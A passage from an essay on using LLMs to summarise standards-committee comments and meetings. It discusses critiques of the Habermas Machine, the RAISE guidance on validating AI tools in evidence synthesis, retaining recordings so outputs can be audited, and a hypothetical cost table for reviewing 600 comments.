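Several critics thought the Habermas Machine gave too much weight to agreement. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra asked whether it helps people find "a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions". Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objected that it confines people to writing and rating opinions in private. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe argued that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim for consensus.

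Private participation is a smaller problem if a committee uses AI only to check its records and still holds its discussions openly. Sætra's criticism is harder to answer, because a compromise in the wording could itself hide the engineer's objection.

Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, also raised the concern that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, challenged the system's equal treatment of participants. In the connector example, a firefighter who has to deal with burning chargers has more at stake than someone who dislikes the plug's colour. ISO and IEC's definition of consensus partly allows for such differences, because it depends on whether an objection is substantial and whose interests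 it represents.

To address some of these problems, Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 follow-up that the system show people how it has predicted their preferences and let them correct the predictions. Its output could also take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which would suit a standards committee much better than a statement of common ground. They describe everything the AI writes as a proposal for people to accept or reject.

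They also warn that participants may misrepresent their opinions to influence the result. A commenter asked to confirm an entry might likewise change "may spark" to "is unsafe". Keeping the original comment beside the entry would let the committee see what had changed. Commenters may add new points, but the committee should record them as new.

Asking contributors to confirm entries also takes a lot of their time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and return. Its solution is to have AI representatives deliberate for people. Having a representative confirm entries would defeat the purpose of confirmation, because it might miss the same mistake as the LLM that wrote them. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its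 main analyses covered 100 groups, though on a reasoning task rather than a dispute between interests.

Many contributors won't reply. A committee can reasonably treat silence about a routine comment as acceptance, but it should contact an objector again before treating the entry for their objection as confirmed.

### RAISE: test the tool before using it

All these checks take place after an AI tool has produced something, but researchers who review evidence also have a rule for the stage before. In October 2025, Cochrane and three similar organisations adopted a joint position supporting RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis (work that combines the results of many studies). *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out this position.

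Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must report any use of AI to make or suggest judgements, along with the tool's version, its limitations and the evidence that it is suitable. They generally don't need to report using AI to correct spelling.

Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish validation from verification. Validation tests whether a tool will perform well enough for a particular review, and they require it when AI screens studies or extracts data. Verification checks that the outputs are correct, and they require it for tasks such as drafting text. ISO and IEC's guidance deals mainly with verification. Under a rule like RAISE's, a secretariat that wanted to sort comments with an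 LLM would first have to show that the LLM worked on similar comments.

The test also has to use material that the developers didn't use to build the tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% honestly. Comments on an earlier draft would make a good test set for a committee, provided nobody used them to write the tool's instructions.

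RAISE doesn't specify how accurate a tool must be. Thomas and Hair say there is no consensus on an acceptable level, and *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) surveyed people in the field because the question was unsettled. Authors can proceed, proceed with extra safeguards or not proceed, but two teams could decide differently based on the same test results. A standards body could avoid some of these differences by setting its own limit for missed objections.

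### Audits need the recording

Audits and validation tests need the original material. Committees usually have the written comments, but meetings are harder to check. ISO and IEC require the secretary to destroy recordings once the committee approves the minutes, and API doesn't allow recording without its lawyers' approval.

In evidence synthesis, *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* published its full dataset and the reviewers' decisions so that others could reproduce the comparison. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise authors to consider not using a tool if they cannot monitor or audit its outputs.

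Standards bodies have better reasons for secrecy than researchers who screen published abstracts, because delegates may share sensitive information and recordings can become evidence in lawsuits. But once a recording is gone, nobody can check whether the LLM left out a delegate's warning.

One compromise is to audit the minutes before the committee approves them. An auditor from the secretariat could compare them with the recording, correct any mistakes and keep only the number of errors of each kind. The body could then publish its error rate without keeping anything that was said.

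The secretary could also keep the recording until the time for appeals has passed and any appeal has finished. At present, the secretary could destroy the recording, which is the best evidence, just before an appeal arrives on the last permitted day. Keeping it for a few more weeks would solve this, with a fairly small loss of confidentiality.

Testing a new version of the LLM is harder, because the old recordings will be gone. A body could keep recordings of a few meetings whose participants had agreed to this use, though people might speak less freely in them. Running the LLM on the secretariat's own computers would keep recordings away from an outside supplier. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* used a local model for free-text material for this reason. Running the LLM locally wouldn't help with lawsuits, since the secretariat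 would still have the recordings.

### An illustration: 600 comments

This hypothetical example uses assumed figures and combines the checks. A committee receives 600 comments on the connector, averaging 100 words each, and 60 contain an objection. An LLM sorts the comments by theme, marks possible objections and drafts a 40-sentence summary with links. Two reviewers share the checking.

| Step | Assumption | Reviewer hours |
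|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the LLM on comments from an earlier draft | 100 comments, 1.5 minutes each | 2.5 |
| 2. Read every new comment and mark objections before seeing the LLM's answers | 600 comments, 1 minute each | 10 |
| 3. Have the second reviewer settle disagreements with the LLM | 80 comments, 3 minutes each | 4 |
| 4. Reread each objection and write an entry linked to the comment | 60 objections, 10 minutes each | 10 |
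| 5. Follow the links in the summary | 40 sentences, 3 minutes each | 2 |
| 6. Audit a random sample of theme labels without seeing the LLM's choices | 100 comments, 1.5 minutes each | 2.5 |
| 7. Send all contributors their entries and deal with corrections | 42 corrections, 10 minutes each | 7 |
| Total | | 38 |

Suppose the first reviewer misses 13% of the objections and the LLM misses 10%, as in the figures for screening abstracts. The reviewer would find about 52 of the 60 objections and miss eight. If the LLM's mistakes were independent of the reviewer's, it would find about seven of those eight, leaving one missing. If it missed half of them, four would be missing.

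Step 7 could still recover them, because the contributors would see that the committee had recorded no objection. The committee should send entries to everyone, because writing only to the known objectors would leave out the people whose objections it had lost. At two minutes per entry, the contributors would spend a total of 20 hours checking entries, in addition to the reviewers' 38.

Replacing the LLM with another person would add about 14 hours. A second reading would take ten hours and sorting the 540 comments without objections about nine, but the five hours spent on steps 1 and 6 would no longer be needed. The LLM would also save the time needed to draft the summary. These savings are useful but much smaller than those the UK government reported for Consult, mainly because a person still reads every comment.

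A committee that could spare only 27 hours should keep steps 2, 4 and 7. Its theme labels would be less reliable and it would probably miss more objections at first, but a person would have read every comment and every contributor could correct the record.
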